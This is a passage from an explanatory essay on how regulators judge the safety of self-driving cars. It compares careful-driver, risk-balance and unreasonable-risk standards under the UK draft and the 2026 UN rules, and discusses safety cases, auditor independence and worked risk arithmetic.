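The draft sets the first as a minimum. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard, since nobody regards "careful and competent" as exceptional for a human. The government answered that no one had defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond international rules would delay the cars and their benefits. According to BIBA (2026), an insurance brokers' association, the consultation was due to close on September 9, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

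The draft contains ten principles and no numerical target. Among other things, a self-driving car should obey traffic law, respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and stay within its design limits. It should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which addresses the cyclist's complaint. The government rejected a target such as "x percent fewer collisions" because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Crash counts also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorize a car.

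Those are sound reasons, but judging a car by its behavior can miss rare failures. The government reasons that if a car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. Driving examiners make the same inference about people, and it works fairly well because a person who handles ordinary traffic sensibly will usually recognize a flood or a loose horse too. Software may not, and a driving test, like a demonstration ride, is too short to reveal most rare errors. The government does plan to use simulation and track tests as well, and the Act requires a yearly report on how the fleet performs.

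Regulators also have to decide how good a careful driver is. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining one as a driver proficient enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. The British draft calls for comparisons with local drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's main benchmark would not meet that condition, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and comes from American roads.

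### Other standards, and the new United Nations rules

A positive risk balance requires only that automated driving do less harm overall than human driving. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took roughly this position in 2017, when it said the cars should be introduced only if they were demonstrably safer than human drivers. Shariff and colleagues note that this leaves open how much safer the cars must be.

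Absence of unreasonable risk is a different kind of test because it doesn't compare the system with human drivers. A European Union regulation requires manufacturers to show that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to its occupants and other road users throughout its life. This can be stricter than a comparison with human drivers, because a risk that the manufacturer could easily remove may be unreasonable even in a car that is much safer than one driven by a person. But whoever applies the test must largely decide what counts as unreasonable.

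The United Nations rules on automated driving combine this test with the careful-driver standard. A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. There are two because some countries approve each type of vehicle before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

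Sources differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected date about a month after adoption, while the British consultation paper gives early 2027. The two instruments may have different dates.

Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also have an audited system for managing safety, record data in each car and report on performance after release. The rules rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with a pass mark, as Japan's representative explained in a session record published by GlobalAutoRegs.

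GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the careful driver a "general concept" and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, with no single approach presumed better. This flexibility lets the rules cover very different technologies, but it also lets one company compare its car with a computer model of an attentive driver while another uses crash statistics. Two cars could therefore meet the same standard even if one would fail the other's test. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but cautions against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

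### One fleet under four tests

Suppose a driverless fleet has nine fatal crashes over a billion miles on city streets, where average human drivers would have 18 and careful ones 12. In four of the nine, the car drove through a temporary red light at roadworks. The company knows about the fault and can fix it in a week.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Pass | 9 fatal crashes are fewer than 18 |
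| Careful driver, judged by crashes | Pass | 9 are fewer than 12 |
| Careful driver, judged by behavior | Fail | A careful driver stops at a temporary red light |
| No unreasonable risk | Probably fail | The company can remove the fault cheaply |

The conflict matters because the cars should keep running if the test is total harm, but stop if it is the standard of behavior. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, the expected number of fatal crashes during the week of the repair is 0.036. If a regulator grounds the fleet and average human drivers cover the same miles, the expected number doubles to 0.072.

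Keeping the cars away from roadworks for the week would be better than either. It would remove the faulty behavior and reduce the expected number to 0.02, if the detours added no new danger. In practice the choice is often less clear, because a company may not know where all the roadworks are. But a regulator that can restrict a fleet's operating domain has more options than one that can only approve or ban the car.

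### How a safety case works

None of these standards specifies what an engineer should test. In a safety case, the manufacturer tries to connect the general standard to particular evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A claim is a statement about the car that could be false. The argument is the reason certain evidence would be enough to believe the claim, and the evidence includes test results, analyses and road records.

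Safety cases came to driverless cars from older industries, including aviation and railways. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, adapted the method for autonomous products. Koopman, the safety engineer, wrote much of the original draft. The standard requires a safety case, lists many hazards and mistakes for the developer to consider, and calls for an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular sensor. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the UN drafts also avoided a single measure of performance.

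Waymo's 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, describes the company's approach, in which the top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Under that claim, it groups hazards by whether they come from the design of the hardware and software, the way the car drives or the running of the service. A car that drives perfectly could still be dangerous if a wheel came off or a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

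Crash comparisons with human drivers are only part of a safety case. Before its first driverless trip, a company has no driverless crash record to justify that trip. Even a later record of fewer crashes than human drivers can't show that the next software release is safe, or that the company has dealt with a hazard too rare to have appeared.

### A short case for one rare hazard

After a collision in San Francisco, a person ended up underneath a driverless Cruise car. The claim in this example safety case is that a driverless car will not drive off while someone is under it. All the evidence in the example is invented.

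| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects that it has hit someone | Track tests with dummies, records of real contacts | A light contact may resemble a bump in the road |
| The software detects a person underneath | 60 tests without a miss | Engineers chose the dummy's positions, and a real impact may damage a sensor |
| The car moves only if a remote assistant approves | 60 trials without a wrong approval | The assistants knew that it was a test |
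| Staying still does no serious harm | Arrival times of emergency crews | The car may be resting on the person or blocking a railway crossing |

Suppose a person ends up under one of a company's cars once every 20 million miles, or about ten times a year in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. If the company wants a car to drive off with someone underneath no more than once in ten years, its cars can make that mistake in at most one of every 100 cases.

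If 60 tests produce no misses, the zero-failure bound puts the miss rate at no more than 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The same is true of the assistants. If each misses one person in 20, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 400 cases. With 120 tests, the company seems to have shown a miss rate four times lower than its goal of one in 100. Testing the whole system directly against that goal would have taken 300 tests.

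An assessor should challenge the word "independent", because the claim could be false even if every test result in the table is correct. The assistant sees the scene through the same cameras as the software, so mud on a lens could mislead both. If the assistant also misses half of the people whom the software misses, the combined rate is one in 40, and a car will drive off with someone underneath about once in four years.

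The claim may also be the wrong one to make. The Waymo that stayed on a teenager's foot in Scottsdale for more than eight minutes would have satisfied it. A better claim would be that the car does whatever causes the person least further harm, but that is much harder to test. Much of the value of writing a safety case comes from finding such problems before they happen on the road.

### When the case persuades its own writers

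People who have to argue that a car is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found this failing in the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, after one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. A driverless fleet's long record could encourage the same assumption.

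A detailed safety case can also look stronger than it is. If it depends on 20 independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36 percent. A long safety case will therefore probably contain at least one false claim, even if each claim is well supported, though a false claim does not always make the car dangerous.

Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers were already biased without them, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. Companies can also assign people to disprove the case and reward them for succeeding. UL 4600 calls for developers to keep monitoring measurements after release that would reveal a false claim. If the case includes the claim that the cars stop for school buses, for example, a single police citation for failing to stop is evidence against it. The company should then revise the case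 as well as the software, but this works only if someone outside the team can insist on it.

### Secrecy and paid auditors

Outsiders can rarely read a full safety case, because it describes the company's designs and known weaknesses. Companies have a fair reason to keep some of that from competitors, and publishing exactly how to confuse a car's sensors would be unwise. But if the case is secret, the public has to trust the company that wrote it. Participants in the British workshops said they distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers. They also said that having data available built their trust, even if they might not look at all of it.

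A regulator can resolve part of this problem by reading the whole safety case in confidence, and the UN rules provide for a review by the relevant authority. The company could then publish a summary without the engineering drawings. It would need to include the unresolved doubts along with the main claims and test results, because a summary without them would be closer to advertising.

Workshop participants counted independent certification and audit, along with data on real-world safety, among the evidence they trusted most. An auditor who depends on the developer for income may not deserve that trust. Suppose one safety case in ten has a serious gap. A strict auditor finds 80 percent of such gaps and a lenient one finds 20 percent, and neither raises false alarms. The chance that a case still has a serious gap is 2.2 percent after the strict auditor passes it and 8.2 percent after the lenient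 one does, compared with 10 percent before any audit. A developer that can choose its auditor and mainly wants to pass will prefer the lenient one.

Auditors answer that a firm known for approving dangerous cars would soon lose its reputation and its other clients. This risk is a weaker deterrent for rare failures, because a gap in the safety case may not cause a crash until years later, after the auditor has collected many fees. Paying auditors from public funds would remove the conflict of interest, but taxpayers would then cover a cost of the robotaxi business.

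It would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor, charge the company a fixed fee and receive the report directly. The company could then not pick a more lenient auditor or withhold an unfavorable report. The regulator would have to find auditors who understand the software well enough to challenge it and who don't expect the company to give them their next job.
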